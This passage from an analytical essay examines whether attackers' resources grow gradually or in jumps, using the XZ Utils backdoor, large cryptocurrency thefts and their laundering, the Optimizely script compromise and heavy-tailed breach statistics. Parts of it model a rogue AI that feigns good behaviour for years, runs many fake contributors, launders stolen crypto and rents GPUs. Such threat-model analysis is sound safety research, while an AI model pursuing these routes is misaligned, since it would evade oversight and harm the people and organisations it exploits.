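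Przymus and Durieux could not see private messages, and Collin had said that Tan was helping him off the mailing list. They found no direct link between Tan and the other suspicious accounts, and they can't tell whether the June 2023 change was part of the plan. They acknowledge that hindsight may have affected how they interpreted ordinary behaviour, and that they studied only one case. They give Tan's involvement as 2.6 years, although their own start and end dates are about 2.4 years apart.

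### About two person-years for a possible million servers

Nobody outside the operation knows how much work it took. The estimate below, in person-years, assumes 29 months of public work up to the discovery, plus the time needed to write and test the hidden code.

| Work | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public work on XZ Utils | 0.5 (one person, one day a week) | 1.2 (one person, half time) | 4.8 (two people, full time) |
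| Running the supporting accounts | 0 (done in the same hours) | 0.2 | 0.5 |
| Writing and testing the backdoor | 0.25 (one person, three months) | 1.0 (two people, six months) | 4.0 (four people, one year) |
| Total | about 0.7 | about 2.4 | about 9 |

At $200,000 per person-year, the total is between $150,000 and $1.9 million, with a middle estimate of about $480,000. A criminal group or a modestly funded agency could afford any of these. But the attacker may have been targeting other projects at the same time. Tan's GitHub account, created in January 2021, also contributed to libarchive, another widely used component, where one early change looks suspicious in retrospect. If the attacker had to target ten projects to get this far with one, the middle estimate rises to $4.8 million.

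The reach of a stable release is much harder to estimate, and the published figures are conjecture. Jones speaks of "millions" of servers in an unofficial video transcript posted by Versolexis, but doesn't explain how he arrived at the number. The Economist's *A stealth attack came close to compromising the world's computers* reports that Linux runs on virtually all publicly accessible internet servers, but most of those servers were not about to install the new version. *Human-Certified Module Repositories for the AI Age* (2026) reports that nearly 30,000 Debian and Ubuntu packages use XZ Utils, but this is a count of programs, not machines. Red Hat found that the backdoor worked only on standard Linux servers with a common type of processor, and not on phones, routers or other small devices.

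If "millions" is right, a cautious count of one million servers works out to about 400,000 per person-year at the middle estimate. As with Orion, the reach would have grown gradually as owners upgraded. Only the holder of a secret key could have used the backdoor, so the attacker would not have had to share the servers with other criminals.

As far as anyone knows, the attacker never used the backdoor, so the actual gain and the leverage ratio were both zero. The defenders reversed the compromise quickly. Debian went back to a clean version on 28 March, a day after Freund's message, and 48 organisations coordinated the wider response. Even so, Debian stopped and rebuilt the machines that assemble its packages, and Red Hat reinstalled every one of its computers that had run the affected Fedora versions. Collin, who posts as Larhzu, did not publish his review of the code and a clean release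 until 29 May.

### Was it growing all along?

One objection to treating cases like XZ Utils as jumps is that the gain was gradual. Tan's standing in the project grew month by month, and the backdoor only made use of it. On this view, a growth model can handle the case if it counts trust as part of the foothold, along with machines and money. Defenders would then have seen a jump only because nobody was tracking that trust.

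The history supports much of this. Trust compounded to some extent, as each role helped Tan get the next one. Tan went from reliable contributor to reviewer, then co-maintainer, then the person who published releases. But after Tan gained the power to publish releases in March 2023, another 11 months of diligent work added little to it.

A bigger difficulty is that the number of machines Tan could reach had almost nothing to do with how much trust Tan had earned. If Tan had spent the same 28 months on a program with 200 users, the trust might have been just as great, but the reach would have been 200 machines. The reach came from the program's existing users, so someone who measured Tan's trust perfectly would still have had to look up where the program was installed to know what was at stake.

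A growth rate can always be fitted afterwards. Going from one machine to a million in 28 months takes steady growth of about 64% a month, which would put the attacker at about 1,000 machines after 14 months. At that point, the end of December 2022, Tan controlled none. But Tan had just gained the ability to change the program without Collin's approval, which was worth far more than 1,000 machines and would not have appeared in any count of them.

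The model can therefore describe the attack only after the fact. It is the wrong tool for judging safety because it tracks the visible foothold, which stayed at zero until shortly before it could have become enormous. As with SolarWinds, a single removal rate doesn't fit, because for 28 months defenders removed none of the trust Tan had gained, then removed all of it within about two days.

The objection is right that preparation limits how often such jumps can happen, because an attacker has to stay undetected throughout. If there were a 5% chance each month that someone would expose the false identity, only about 24% of attempts would last 28 months (0.95^28 ≈ 0.24). At 10% a month, about 5% would. A rogue AI that defenders are actively hunting might find it very hard to keep up two years of good behaviour.

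Przymus and Durieux expect language models to reduce the work of building this kind of credibility, since so much of Tan's work was routine. That would cut the person-years of labor, but probably not the months of waiting, which depend on how quickly other people come to trust a newcomer. An AI could, however, run a hundred false contributors in parallel with not much more effort than one would take, although they would have to avoid giving each other away.

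### What one near miss can show

Because it took so much luck to catch this attempt, Schneier believes that similar operations have already succeeded unnoticed. His reasoning is sound up to a point. If defenders catch only one attempt in ten, each one they catch should make us suspect several others, but how many depends heavily on what we assumed beforehand.

To show how heavily, this example counts only attempts that get as far as a tainted release of an important open-source program. It assumes that attackers make an average of 0.2, 2 or 20 such attempts in a decade, with the three averages equally likely. It also assumes that defenders catch either 50% or 10% of them, again with equal odds, and that they have caught exactly one. If the average is λ and the chance of catching each attempt is p, the probability of exactly one catch is λp × e^(−λp). The table applies Bayes' rule, which raises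 or lowers the odds of each average according to how well it predicts that single catch.

| | Defenders catch 50% | Defenders catch 10% |
|---|---|---|
| Probability that the average is 0.2 | 20% | 4% |
| Probability that the average is 2 | 80% | 36% |
| Probability that the average is 20 | 0.1% | 60% |
| Expected number never caught | 0.8 | 11 |
| Overall probability of exactly one catch | 15.3% | 15.1% |

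The expected number of unseen successes is about 14 times higher in the right-hand column. But the two columns predict what happened almost equally well, so the single catch barely helps us choose between them. The priors matter just as much. If we rule out an average of 20 from the start, the 11 in the right-hand column falls to 1.6.

The lucky discovery is also evidence about how many attempts succeed unseen. Suppose that 80% of catches would be lucky if defenders catch 10% of attempts, but only 20% would be if they catch half, because good defenders would find most attempts through routine checks. A lucky discovery then raises the probability that defenders catch only 10% from about 50% to 80%, and the expected number of unseen successes from about 6 to about 9. I would not put much weight on this result, since the 80% and 20% are guesses.

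It is also unclear how lucky the discovery was. Freund found the backdoor unusually early, but someone else could have found it. Other people had already noticed errors caused by the tainted versions, and a stable release would have exposed many more administrators to a half-second delay. Perhaps luck affected only when someone found the backdoor, but a delay of a few months could still have done serious damage.

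### Searches for similar takeovers

On 15 April 2024 two foundations that support open-source software, OpenSSF and OpenJS, warned maintainers that XZ Utils might not be an isolated case. *Open Source Security (OpenSSF) and OpenJS Foundations Issue Alert for Social Engineering* (Ginn and Arasaratnam, 2024) described a series of suspicious emails to OpenJS, which hosts JavaScript projects used by billions of websites, and called it a credible takeover attempt. None of the senders got privileged access, The Record reported, and OpenJS found suspicious patterns at two other popular JavaScript projects. Four days after the alert, maintainers were still combing through their code and the extent of the problem was unclear, according to Axios' *Open-source developers face a potential social-engineering crisis* (2024). These cases suggest that somebody may have been trying the same approach elsewhere,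 though sending suspicious emails falls far short of getting malicious code into a release.

*Beneath the Mask* (Nealon, 2025) reports a more systematic search for other contributors who resembled Tan, covering XZ Utils and 19 projects connected to systemd. One warning sign was a newcomer approving their own changes without anyone else's review, which Tan had first done ten months after starting. Of the 1,996 people who had proposed changes on GitHub, 40 had approved their own at least once. After Nealon excluded long-standing contributors and other irrelevant cases, four remained. One was Tan, and the other three had innocent explanations. One of those three had taken over a project after meeting its previous maintainer in person, and had begun approving their own changes after only two months, much sooner than Tan.

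The search shows that defenders can count the people with the power to change widely used programs, which is closer to the right quantity. It provides little evidence about how many other attackers like Tan there are. If 5% of comparable projects had one, a search of 19 projects would still find none about 38% of the time (0.95^19 ≈ 0.38), even if it never missed a case. Nealon had also tuned the filters to the one known attacker, so an impostor who always waited for someone else's approval would have passed them.

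## Turning access into money: exchange thefts and failed harvests

The XZ Utils attacker nearly gained access to a great many servers and, as far as anyone knows, earned nothing. To profit, the attacker would have had to find something worth taking on each server and then find a buyer for it. A thief who gets control of an exchange's wallet can skip both steps because the wallet contains money, so at the moment of the theft the thief gains the full value of what they can access.

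These thefts are also unusually easy to study because most cryptocurrencies run on a *blockchain*, a public record of every payment. Anyone can see how much left the victim's wallet and which addresses received it, but it is much harder to find out how much the thieves eventually got for the coins.

### Four days inside a supplier

On 21 February 2025 the exchange Bybit lost about $1.5 billion in ether, the currency of the Ethereum network, in the largest cryptocurrency theft up to then. The break-in happened at another company, Safe. According to the Wilson Center's *The Bybit Heist*, Bybit required several employees to sign each transfer of this kind, and they signed through Safe's product. Earlier that month someone had tricked one of Safe's developers and taken over his workstation. The Hacker News' *Hackers Stole $1.5 Billion in Bybit Heist* (2025) reported that Safe, which brought in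 the security company Mandiant to investigate, blamed a North Korean group known as TraderTraitor.

The attackers altered Safe's software on 17 February. According to the trade publication Ledger Insights, the altered version acted only on Bybit's wallet, so Safe's other customers lost nothing. On 21 February Bybit's staff approved what looked like a routine transfer, and the money went to the attackers. They removed their changes soon afterwards. Requiring several signatures didn't help, because every signer relied on Safe's software.

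The thieves probably left Safe's other customers alone deliberately, because a theft from a smaller customer on 18 February might have alerted Safe before Bybit made its large transfer. Unlike the SVR after SolarWinds, they needed to exploit only one customer, and they stole the money at most three weeks after compromising the developer's workstation.

### Where the money went

Bybit couldn't cancel the transfer, so it could only trace the money and ask other companies to freeze it. On 4 March its chief executive, Ben Zhou, said that 77% of the funds were still traceable, 20% had "gone dark" and 3% were frozen. By 21 April, he said, about 4%, or roughly $54 million, was frozen and about 28%, or $390 million, had gone dark. Investigators could still see where the other two-thirds or so was, but they couldn't recover it unless it passed through a company willing to stop it.

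Chainalysis, a company that traces cryptocurrency payments, describes a laundering cycle of roughly 45 days after a large North Korean theft. Zhou's April figures date from 59 days after the theft, so by that pattern the thieves should have nearly finished. This is possible, because investigators can keep tracing coins that the thieves have already sold. The traceable share is therefore a poor measure of how much the thieves still had left to launder.

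Two large thefts in April 2026 went differently. Both hit *decentralised finance*, or DeFi, in which programs on a blockchain do the work of a bank or exchange. Drift, a trading platform, lost $295 million on 1 April, according to its *Recovery plan for affected users* (2026). The first estimate, in TRM Labs' *North Korean Hackers Attack Drift Protocol In USD 285 Million Heist* (2026), was $285 million. KelpDAO lost about $292 million on 18 April.

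Part of the KelpDAO money passed through Arbitrum, a network built on top of Ethereum. Usually no central authority can undo a crypto payment, but Arbitrum has a security council with emergency powers. Three days after the theft, the council moved 30,766 ether, worth about $71 million and almost a quarter of the total, into a wallet the thieves couldn't use, according to The Block's *Arbitrum freezes $71 million worth of ETH stolen in Kelp DAO exploit*. A partial freeze also warns thieves to move the rest quickly, and these thieves sped up shortly afterwards. On the day of the freeze, Bloomberg's *Hackers Behind $300 Million Crypto Theft Now Laundering Loot* (2026) reported that they had moved about $175 million into two new wallets and were sending it through services that hide where money comes from.

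About a month after the Drift theft, Drift reported that the thieves had cashed out very little, and that about 130,259 ether, worth about $293 million, was sitting in four wallets that exchanges had been warned about. Defenders had frozen about $3.4 million. On 23 July, 113 days after the theft, the thieves put $44 million through a mixer called Tornado Cash in under two hours, according to The Defiant's *Tornado Cash Logs 968 Deposits in Busiest Day of 2026, L2Beat Says* (2026). A *mixer* pools many people's deposits and pays them out to new addresses, so that outsiders can't easily match deposits to payouts.

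| Theft | Taken | Frozen | Laundered or on its way |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bybit, after two months | about $1.4 billion at Zhou's valuation | about 4% | about 28% untraceable |
| KelpDAO, after three days | $292 million | 24% | about 60% |
| Drift, after 113 days | $295 million | about 1% | at least 15% |

The rows cover different periods, and the last column mixes money that investigators had lost track of with money they were still tracking, so the table can't be used to rank the defenders. It does suggest that freezing alone rarely recovers most of the stolen money. KelpDAO's share was the highest, but that depended on the thieves leaving money on a network whose managers could intervene.

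### A large theft by a rich thief

Chainalysis estimates that North Korean groups stole at least $2.02 billion in crypto in 2025 and $6.75 billion in all (Payment Expert, *North Korea-linked hackers stole $2bn in crypto in 2025*, 2025). The 2025 thefts made up roughly 59% of the more than $3.4 billion stolen worldwide that year (Garcia, *North Korea stole a record amount of crypto*, 2025, citing the same research). They were up 51% from the year before, which implies about $1.34 billion in 2024. The groups took more in a single transfer from Bybit than in all of 2024.

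The Bybit theft was less dramatic compared with everything the thieves had stolen before. Their total before 2025 was about $4.7 billion, so Bybit added roughly a third, which isn't a jump.

But the groups had stolen that $4.7 billion over the years, and had presumably spent much of it or lost it to launderers. If they had little left in February 2025, the Bybit theft multiplied their money by more than the $4.7 billion total would imply. Nobody outside North Korea knows how much of the earlier money they had left or how much of the Bybit money they kept, so the next table uses several values.

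| Share of earlier thefts still held | Held before Bybit | Multiple if they kept all of Bybit | Multiple if they kept half |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | $4.7 billion | 1.3 | 1.2 |
| 50% | $2.35 billion | 1.6 | 1.3 |
| 10% | $0.47 billion | 4.2 | 2.6 |

Even the largest multiple is only a little over four, and counting the groups' staff, equipment and state support would lower it further. A growth model could treat the Bybit theft as one year of unusually high growth.

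The leverage ratio was still very high. If the operation took ten person-years at $200,000 each, the rate used for XZ Utils, it cost $2 million. It yielded $1.5 billion, so the ratio was 750, or 75 if the thieves kept only a tenth of the money. The Drift thieves put in more than $1 million of their own capital and spent months meeting people in person, according to the law firm Crowell & Moring's *Drift Protocol Exploit* (2026). That makes the ratio at most 295, and counting wages would lower it further. A high leverage ratio means that a theft brought in far more than it cost, but it is a poor measure of how much stronger the thief became.

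### What one person managed to keep

The best-documented candidate for a jump in resources may be Andean Medjedovic, a Canadian with a master's degree in mathematics. In the U.S. Department of Justice's *Canadian National Charged With Stealing Approximately $65 Million in Cryptocurrency*, prosecutors allege that he took $16.5 million from the DeFi platform Indexed Finance in October 2021 and $48.8 million from the DeFi platform KyberSwap in November 2023. No court has convicted him. He denied the accusations in a Serbian court, but DL News' *A wallet tied to one of crypto’s most notorious hackers* reports that he doesn't dispute his involvement and calls what he did legitimate trading.

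In both thefts, according to the indictment, he traded with hundreds of millions of dollars in borrowed cryptocurrency, so he needed skill much more than money of his own. If he had $50,000 in 2021, which is a guess, the first theft brought in 330 times that amount. The second was three times as large in dollars but raised his running total only about fourfold.

KyberSwap counted $54.7 million in losses, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *KyberSwap Says Hackers Stole $55m in Crypto*. That total includes about $5.7 million that other people's automated trading programs extracted during the attack. The programs' owners agreed to return 90% of it. Without that $5.7 million, the loss is $49 million, which is close to the prosecutors' figure.

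KyberSwap offered the attacker a 10% reward, about $4.9 million, for returning the money. Detektor's *Canadian Crypto Fugitive Slips Dragnet in Serbia Surfaces in Bosnia* (2026) reports that he turned it down and demanded control of the platform in exchange for returning half. Prosecutors later charged Medjedovic with attempted extortion over that demand.

Converting the rest into spendable money has been slow and expensive. After one service froze several of his transfers, he allegedly agreed to pay an undercover agent about $80,000, a 16% fee, to release roughly $500,000. Serbian police arrested him in 2024 and held him for 105 days. Detektor found that more than $6 million connected to the thefts moved into Tornado Cash during that time. An accomplice may have moved it, since prosecutors say he had help with laundering. Detaining him didn't secure the money, because anyone with the keys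 to a wallet can use it from anywhere.

By 2026, after a further transfer of about $13.5 million, the total laundered had reached almost $25 million, or 38% of the alleged thefts, according to DL News. If investigators found all of it, he can have turned at most that much into clean money. The only large purchase on public record is $300,000 for a lobbying firm to seek a presidential pardon. He has been a fugitive for most of the time since December 2021. But if he started with $50,000, even $5 million of usable money would be a hundredfold gain, so a sudden jump in resources is possible even when most of the stolen money can't be used.

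In the other two well-known cases of this kind, the thief lost most of the money. In August 2021 someone, apparently acting alone, took about $610 million from Poly Network, a service that moves assets between blockchains. For a few days this was perhaps the most extreme jump in resources by an individual on record, but the attacker returned nearly all of the money within weeks. Poly Network had offered a $500,000 reward, and the issuer of one of the stolen currencies had frozen about $33 million.

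Ilya Lichtenstein kept his stolen money for longer. In 2016 he stole about 120,000 bitcoin, then worth some $71 million, from the exchange Bitfinex. He had moved only about a fifth of the coins by February 2022, when US authorities found the keys in his online storage and seized about 94,000 coins, by then worth $3.6 billion. A growth model would have included the money in his resources long before the seizure reversed most of the theft.

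These three cases are famous because the sums were huge, so they can't show how often a lone thief succeeds. But they suggest that a thief's ability to spend the money grows much more slowly than the balance in the wallet.

### 178 organisations and $7,040

Optimizely makes software for testing different versions of a web page. On 16 November 2026 an attacker added malicious code to scripts that its customers run on their websites. Scott Helme's company Report URI, which monitors such scripts, found the code in 188 of the 1,611 it checked. Those 188 scripts belonged to 178 organisations, including the BBC, CNN and Zoom, and the true number was probably higher, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Optimizely Flaw Exploited to Serve Malicious Code*.

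The code replaced cryptocurrency addresses on the page with the attacker's own, so that payments meant for others would go to the attacker. By 19:25 UTC, about 15 hours after Report URI's first sighting, the attacker's wallets had received about $7,040, or $40 per organisation. The Bybit thieves targeted a single customer and took more than 200,000 times as much.

One victim accounted for most of even that small amount. Frances (2026), in *Optimizely Attack Infects 178 Websites, Targets Crypto Wallets*, found five payments worth about $5,500 in the attacker's bitcoin wallet, and a single payment made up 89% of that sum. Without that victim, the day's takings would have been a little over $2,000.

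Millions of people use these sites, but few visitors to a site like the BBC are there to send bitcoin, and the code could earn money this way only from visitors who were about to make a payment. An attacker who broke into less well-known sites with more visitors in the middle of a transaction would probably have made more money.

The $7,040 is a minimum. From 13:43 the code also copied card details that visitors typed into the websites' own forms, and it tried to break into iPhones and iPads running old software. Report URI can't tell how many cards, login cookies or devices the attacker got, according to Search Engine Journal's *Optimizely Says Attacker Used A Signup Flaw To Inject Malware*. To use invented numbers, 5,000 cards sold at $10 each would raise the total to about $57,000, or $320 per organisation. A few compromised phones belonging to the right people could be worth far more.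 But until someone finds evidence of what the attacker did with the data, a model should treat it as access, not gain.

### From stolen coins to computing power

Optimizely's attacker earned money only while the code was running, and all the infected scripts Report URI had found were clean by 23:11, less than 19 hours after the first sighting. An exchange thief, however, already has the money when the victim notices, so what matters then is whether defenders can warn other companies before the thief moves it out of reach. Global Ledger, a company that sells tracing services, put the delay between a theft and its disclosure at 37.2 hours in early 2025 and 17.7 hours in early 2026. The shorter delay should help, but the Drift thieves put $44 million through a mixer in two hours.

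Those thieves may not have hidden the money very well. Deposits into Tornado Cash that day came to about $57 million, and theirs made up 77% of that. A mixer works by making each payout look as though it could belong to any of many depositors, which is harder when most of the money comes from one of them. Detektor reports that TRM Labs, which sells tracing software, says the software can often follow coins through Tornado Cash anyway. Small sums are easier to hide among other people's, but hiding a large theft that way takes months.

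Turning stolen coins into money has also taken people, at least until now. Medjedovic allegedly kept a step-by-step manual for moving money through a mixer and had an accomplice, and he and others opened exchange accounts under false names. An AI system could do much of this repetitive work around the clock. Automation wouldn't help with finding someone to accept the coins, which may be the harder problem. Kyle Armstrong, a former FBI agent now at TRM Labs, told Detektor that few landlords or car dealers accept cryptocurrency.

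Thieves with large hauls therefore sell their coins to professional launderers. Bloomberg's *Chinese Money Laundering Groups Drive Crypto Crime* (2026) cites a Chainalysis estimate that Chinese-language networks handled $16.1 billion of the more than $82 billion in illicit cryptocurrency laundered in 2025, or about $44 million a day. At that rate, the networks would have needed about 34 days to launder the Bybit money if they had done nothing else, which is roughly consistent with the 45-day cycle. But the Senate Banking Committee's *National security advisory open source reporting on risks posed by digital assets* also cites TRM Labs, which puts the networks' volume at over $100 billion. At that rate, they could launder the Bybit money in less than six days.

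A rogue AI would need someone to sell it computing power. Suppose it can rent H100 chips, no questions asked, at an assumed price of $2 an hour. The 150 chips in the earlier example would cost about $2.6 million a year. The almost $25 million laundered from the KyberSwap and Indexed Finance thefts would be enough to rent about 1,400 chips for a year, more than nine times as many. For an attacker with 150 chips, a theft of that size by one skilled person could replace about two years of growth at 10% a month.

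Renting 150,000 chips, or 1% of the world's total, would cost about $2.6 billion a year. The entire Bybit theft would pay for less than seven months, even if none of it were frozen or lost to launderers. An order of that size would also be hard to place anonymously, since only a few companies have that many chips and they would presumably want to know who was paying. When the money ran out, the AI would lose the chips unless it had found a way to earn the rent.

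## How often very large gains occur

The thefts in the last section ranged from about $7,040 to $1.5 billion. Such a wide range is normal for break-ins. Most are small, and a few very large ones account for much of the total, a pattern statisticians call a *heavy tail*. How often an attacker could expect a very large gain depends on how quickly events become rarer as they get larger. Researchers have measured this for stolen personal records, insurance claims and victims' losses in dollars, and the sizes of cryptocurrency thefts allow a rough check.

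### What the tail exponent means

The simplest heavy-tailed distribution is a *power law*. Above some minimum size u,

chance that an event is larger than y = (u/y)^a

The number a is the *tail exponent*, and extreme events are more common when it is smaller. Suppose the smallest theft worth counting is $10,000. The table gives the sizes that thefts would exceed under four values of a.

| Tail exponent | Half exceed | 1 in 10 exceeds | 1 in 100 exceeds | 1 in 1,000 exceeds |
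|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | $16,000 | $46,000 | $215,000 | $1 million |
| 1.0 | $20,000 | $100,000 | $1 million | $10 million |
| 0.74 | $26,000 | $225,000 | $5 million | $113 million |
| 0.4 | $57,000 | $3.2 million | $1 billion | $316 billion |

The typical theft is about the same in every row, so someone who has seen only a few thefts would struggle to tell the rows apart. The last figure is unrealistic, so an exponent that low can only hold up to some limit.

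A power law with an exponent of 1 or less and no upper limit has no finite average. With an exponent of 0.74, a theft ten times larger is 5.5 times rarer (10^0.74 ≈ 5.5), so each tenfold range of sizes adds about 1.8 times as much to the total as the range below it. Any real list of thefts has a finite average, but that average keeps rising as the list gets longer. The average of 10,000 thefts would typically be about five times the average of 100, even if the thieves and their victims had not changed. About 11 of those 10,000 thefts would exceed $100 million, while a list of 100 would have only about a 10% chance of including one that large.

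The exponent also affects how common jumps are for attackers with different starting resources. In the 0.74 row, about 3% of successful thefts would bring an attacker with $100,000 at least ten times that amount, compared with about 0.1% for an attacker with $10 million. This assumes that both attackers can carry out the same thefts, which is doubtful.

To estimate the exponent, researchers usually take all the events above a threshold, divide each one's size by the threshold, and average the natural logarithms of the results. The estimate is 1 divided by that average. For example, events at 1.5, 4 and 10 times the threshold give logarithms of 0.41, 1.39 and 2.30, which average 1.36, so the estimate is 0.73. Three events are far too few for a reliable estimate, because the error shrinks only with the square root of the number of events. With 100 events, it is about 10% of the estimate.

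### Stolen records

Later studies build on an early measurement by Maillart and Sornette, in *Heavy-tailed distribution of cyber-risks*, first published in 2010. They studied 956 thefts and leaks of personal data, mostly in the United States, between 2000 and November 2008, and measured each by the number of people's records it exposed. Above about 70,000 records, the tail exponent was 0.7 ± 0.1. The number of events rose steeply until July 2006 and then levelled off, but the distribution of sizes hardly changed, and it was about the same for businesses, schools, government agencies and medical institutions. With an exponent of 0.7, the total number of stolen records grows roughly as time to the power 1.4 even if events occur at a constant rate, so doubling the period would typically multiply the total by about 2.6.

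Maillart and Sornette also suggested that the sizes of the victims alone could explain the heavy tail. The number of organisations above a given size is roughly inversely proportional to that size, so about a tenth as many have ten times the staff. The worst breaches grow faster than the organisations, roughly as staff numbers to the power 1.3. Together, these patterns predict a tail exponent of 1/1.3, or about 0.77, which is within the error of the measured 0.7. Maillart and Sornette concluded that an attacker already inside an organisation needs about the same effort to take many records as to take a few.

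That would fit the idea that the size of a jump depends on the victim, not the attacker. But this is an inference from two fitted numbers, and the study did not measure attackers' effort. A later paper, *The Extreme Risk of Personal Data Breaches & The Erosion of Privacy* (Wheatley, Maillart and Sornette, 2016), measured companies by stock-market value instead of staff. Companies ten times larger were victims about four times as often, and their worst breaches were about 4.6 times as large, up to a company value of about $10 billion. Above that value, breaches stopped growing with company size. Large companies also suffered many small breaches, perhaps because an attacker often gets into only one division.

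### Is there a largest possible event?

The 2016 study covered 619 breaches of more than 50,000 records between January 2007 and April 2015. Its estimate of the tail exponent fell from 0.57 to 0.37 over that period, so the largest breaches were becoming more extreme, although the number of breaches above 50,000 records stayed at about 76 a year. It also found signs of a maximum breach size, estimated at about 200 million records and projected to grow by half within five years. Without a maximum, exponents this low would imply an infinite average breach size. A finite average matters a great deal to insurers and might reassure defenders.

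The estimate soon proved too low. *Data breaches in the catastrophe framework & beyond* (Wheatley, Hofmann and Sornette, 2019) used data up to September 2017 that included a single breach of 3 billion records, 15 times the supposed maximum. There must be some upper limit, since no company has infinitely many customers, but a limit estimated from past events is a poor guide to what an unusually large victim could lose.

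The 2019 study also separated outside attacks from lost laptops, accidental leaks and theft by insiders. Only the outside attacks were getting larger. Their exponent fell from 0.6–0.7 before 2007 to 0.3–0.4 after 2015. For attacks since 2014, Wheatley and colleagues compared a plain power law with a capped power law and a *lognormal* distribution. In a lognormal distribution, the logarithms of the sizes follow a bell curve, so very large events eventually become rare much faster than under a power law. The capped power law and the lognormal both fitted better than the plain power law, but statistical tests didn't show which of the two fitted better.

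The two alternatives give similar estimates for breaches of the sizes already seen but different ones for larger breaches. The researchers set the cap at the largest breach on record, so the capped version rules out anything bigger, while the lognormal allows it. More data on ordinary breaches would therefore do little to show which is more accurate.

Even a model that fits well gives very wide forecasts. In 2018 Wheatley and colleagues forecast how many records attackers would take in the United States in the second half of the year. Their median was 0.5 billion, and they gave a 5% chance of more than 7 billion. They later reported a provisional count of about 4.5 billion and described it as close to the median, but it is nine times the median, so one of the figures may be a misprint. If both figures are correct, the outcome was still within the range they had considered reasonably likely.

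### A hundred times larger than MOVEit

The number of stolen records measures how much data a single victim can lose, but for supply-chain compromises, the number of victims per event is more useful. Henderson, Solomko and colleagues (2026), in *Simplifying Cyber Cat(astrophe)s with Cyber Kittens*, estimated this from cyber insurance claims filed between 2020 and 2024. They had a language model use each claim's description to separate one-off incidents from those that shared a cause with other claims. This produced more than 150 events with at least two victims, drawn from over 5,000 claims. When they checked 600 claims by hand, they found four mistakes.

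Each event's size was measured by the number of organisations that filed a claim, with more weight given to years with fewer claims. Money would have been a more natural measure, but insurers' payouts stop at the policy limit, and many claims were still open. By this measure, known disasters ranked near the top. The largest event was the 2023 break-in through MOVEit, a file-transfer program, and the third largest was the faulty CrowdStrike update of 2024, which had no attacker.

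The tail exponent was 0.74, close to what Maillart and Sornette had found for stolen records almost two decades earlier. Henderson and colleagues report it as 1.74 because they describe the probability of an event of a given size, not of that size or larger, which adds 1 to the exponent. This seems to have caused an error in the equation for how much rarer a ten times larger event is. The equation shows an exponent of 1.74, but its published answer, a factor of 5.5, is correct and matches an exponent of 0.74. An exponent of 1.74 would give a factor of 55.

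They then estimated how often events of various sizes should occur. To measure the uncertainty, they drew 10,000 random samples from the events in their data, fitted a power law to each and averaged the results.

| Size compared with MOVEit | Average time between events | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| The same | 4.2 years | 2.9 years |
| 10 times | 28 years | 40 years |
| 100 times | 206 years | 621 years |
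| 250 times | 474 years | 1,904 years |
| 1,000 times | 906 years | 4,486 years |

The standard deviation is three times the 206-year average, which suggests that a minority of samples with extremely long intervals pulled the average up. Applying the factor of 5.5 twice to the 4.2 years for a MOVEit-sized event gives about 127 years, or roughly a 0.8% chance each year, compared with 0.5% for 206 years. Both estimates assume that the conditions of 2020 to 2024 will continue unchanged for a century or more, which is unrealistic, so neither is a forecast of when the next such event will come.

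Historical data allow only a rough check of the model. A published list of 24 cyber catastrophes over 30 years includes nine events since 1998 that cost at least ten times as much as MOVEit, assuming MOVEit cost $1 billion. The model predicts about one. But most of the losses on the list date from 1998 to 2004, and only one event since 2005 cost ten times as much as the $1.7 billion CrowdStrike outage. The model's prediction therefore seems either far too low or about right, depending on the period and the event used for comparison.

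Very large events may be rarer than the table suggests. A lognormal distribution and a power law that tapers off both fitted the claims slightly better than the plain power law, though the difference was not significant. Henderson and colleagues kept the plain version because they wanted a worst case. They also point out that victims react. During the NotPetya attack, companies that had not yet been hit switched off their computers as the news spread. Such reactions would limit the largest events most, since small ones are often over before anyone hears about them.

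### A handful of thefts

The amounts taken in cryptocurrency thefts are closer to what an attacker gains, at least at the moment of the theft. In 2025 the largest theft was more than 1,000 times the median, according to Chainalysis figures in Asia Times. The ratio had never been that high before. The top three thefts made up 69% of all losses from services such as exchanges. Most hacks have always been fairly small and a few enormous, Chainalysis said, according to PYMNTS's *Crypto Thefts Reached $3.4 Billion in 2025*.

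Other counts show a similar concentration, although they cover different periods and define incidents differently. Immunefi, which runs reward programmes for people who report security flaws, counted 191 attacks in 2024 and 2025, according to Coinlive. The average loss was $24.5 million and the median about $2.2 million. The security company Blockaid counted 212 attacks in the first half of 2026, according to Unchained (2026).

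| Count | Incidents | Share of losses from the largest |
|---|---|---|
| Chainalysis, 2025 | not given | 69% from three |
| Immunefi, 2024–2025 | 191 | 62% from five, 73% from ten |
| Blockaid, first half of 2026 | 212 | 64% from four |

The four largest thefts in Blockaid's data totaled about $707 million, an average of $177 million. The other 208 totaled about $358 million, an average of $1.7 million.

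Immunefi's figures give a crude estimate of the exponent, a. Bybit's loss was about 680 times the median. If thefts follow a power law from the median upwards, the largest of 191 should typically be about (191/2)^(1/a) times the median, which gives an exponent of 0.7. The agreement with the other studies is encouraging, but the estimate depends on a single theft, and chance variation in the size of the largest theft alone could put the true exponent anywhere from about 0.6 to 1.0.

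One theft can also reverse the apparent trend. Losses in the first half of 2026 were lower than a year earlier, but about 28% higher if the Bybit theft is excluded from the 2025 figure, according to CertiK, a security company. Incident counts are hardly more reliable. The Defiant's *Crypto Hacks Hit Record 212 Incidents in H1 2026* (2026) reports that Blockaid's count of 212 for those six months was 3.4 times its count for all of 2025. That implies about 62 incidents in 2025, whereas Immunefi counted 97. Loss totals for the first half of 2026 differ too. Blockaid's was more than $1.1 billion, while The Block's *Crypto hack losses fall below $1 billion in H1 2026* reported roughly $972 million from Immunefi.

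Lists of thefts combine those by lone thieves with those by state-backed teams, which take much of the money at the top. *Over $3.4 billion in crypto stolen throughout 2025* (The Record, 2025) reports Chainalysis's estimate that North Korean groups were responsible for 76% of the value stolen from services that year. Blockaid attributed the two largest thefts of early 2026, from KelpDAO and Drift, to North Korea. The other two thefts in its top four, from the platforms Resolv and CowSwap, totaled about $130 million. The distribution of a small attacker's gains might have a similar exponent but a much lower maximum, because the biggest targets take months of preparation, but we can't tell from the published totals.

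### From losses to gains

All of these studies except the counts of stolen coins measure what victims lost. In *Cyber Risk Frequency, Severity and Insurance Viability*, Malavasi, Peters and colleagues (2021) measured dollar losses using a commercial database of 132,126 incidents from 2008 to 2020. Only 3,792 had a dollar figure and enough company information to be usable. Their estimates of the tail exponent were mostly below 0.5. For malicious data breaches, the average loss was $24.9 million and the median $0.53 million. Processing errors, mostly software bugs, faulty hardware and users' mistakes, had the highest average loss of any incident type, at $86.4 million, but attackers gained nothing from them.

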